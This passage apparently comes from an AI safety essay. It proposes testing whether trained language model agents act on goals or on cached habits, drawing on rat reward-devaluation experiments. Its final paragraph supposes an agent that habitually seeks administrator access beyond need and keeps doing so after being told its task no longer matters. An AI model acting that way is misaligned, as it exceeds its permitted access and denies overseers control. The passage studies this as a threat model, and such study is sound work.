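Developers could run such a comparison on language models by training an agent to collect two kinds of records, using a different tool for each, and giving it a final reward for the total. After training, the agent reads that one kind of record is now worthless and continues the task without feedback. If it knows what each tool is for and acts on the records' current value, it should use the tool for the worthless records less and the other tool at least as much as before. The second tool corresponds to the other pellet in Adams and Dickinson's experiment. The developers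 should pay particular attention to the first actions in an episode, because they are furthest from the reward.

A pass would be hard to interpret if the model had already learned to obey such messages, for the same reason that an agent with cached values can pass after practising with spoiled grain. The developers could make the change less familiar. For example, the agent might find an old email showing that nobody uses one kind of record any more, and have to infer that collecting more of those records is pointless.

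### Habits and power

Even if final rewards did produce many habits, the agent could still have goals. Balleine and Dezfouli argue that habits and goal-directed control work together. With practice, a rat may combine pressing the lever and approaching the tray into a single sequence. The steps run automatically, but the rat can still start the sequence in order to get the food. Kool and colleagues give the example of someone who checks the traffic reports out of habit and uses them to plan the way home. They add that habits can also drive the choice of goals.

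Habit and goal can also control different aspects of one action. In an experiment that Balleine and Dezfouli describe, rats learned to alternate two actions, so the food from the first always came just before the second. After the rats had stopped responding, a free piece of the first food served as a signal that made them perform the second action, even if the experimenters had devalued that food. But the rats performed the second action less vigorously if the experimenters had devalued the food it earned.

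A habitual agent can still be harmful. Suppose an agent has often needed administrator access to complete its tasks. States in which it has this access will have high cached values, so in familiar situations the agent will try to get access even without a plan for using it. Telling the agent that its task no longer matters may not stop it, because the cached value doesn't depend on why access was useful. It would probably be worse than a planner at finding new ways to gain power, since its values are reliable only in situations that resemble its training.
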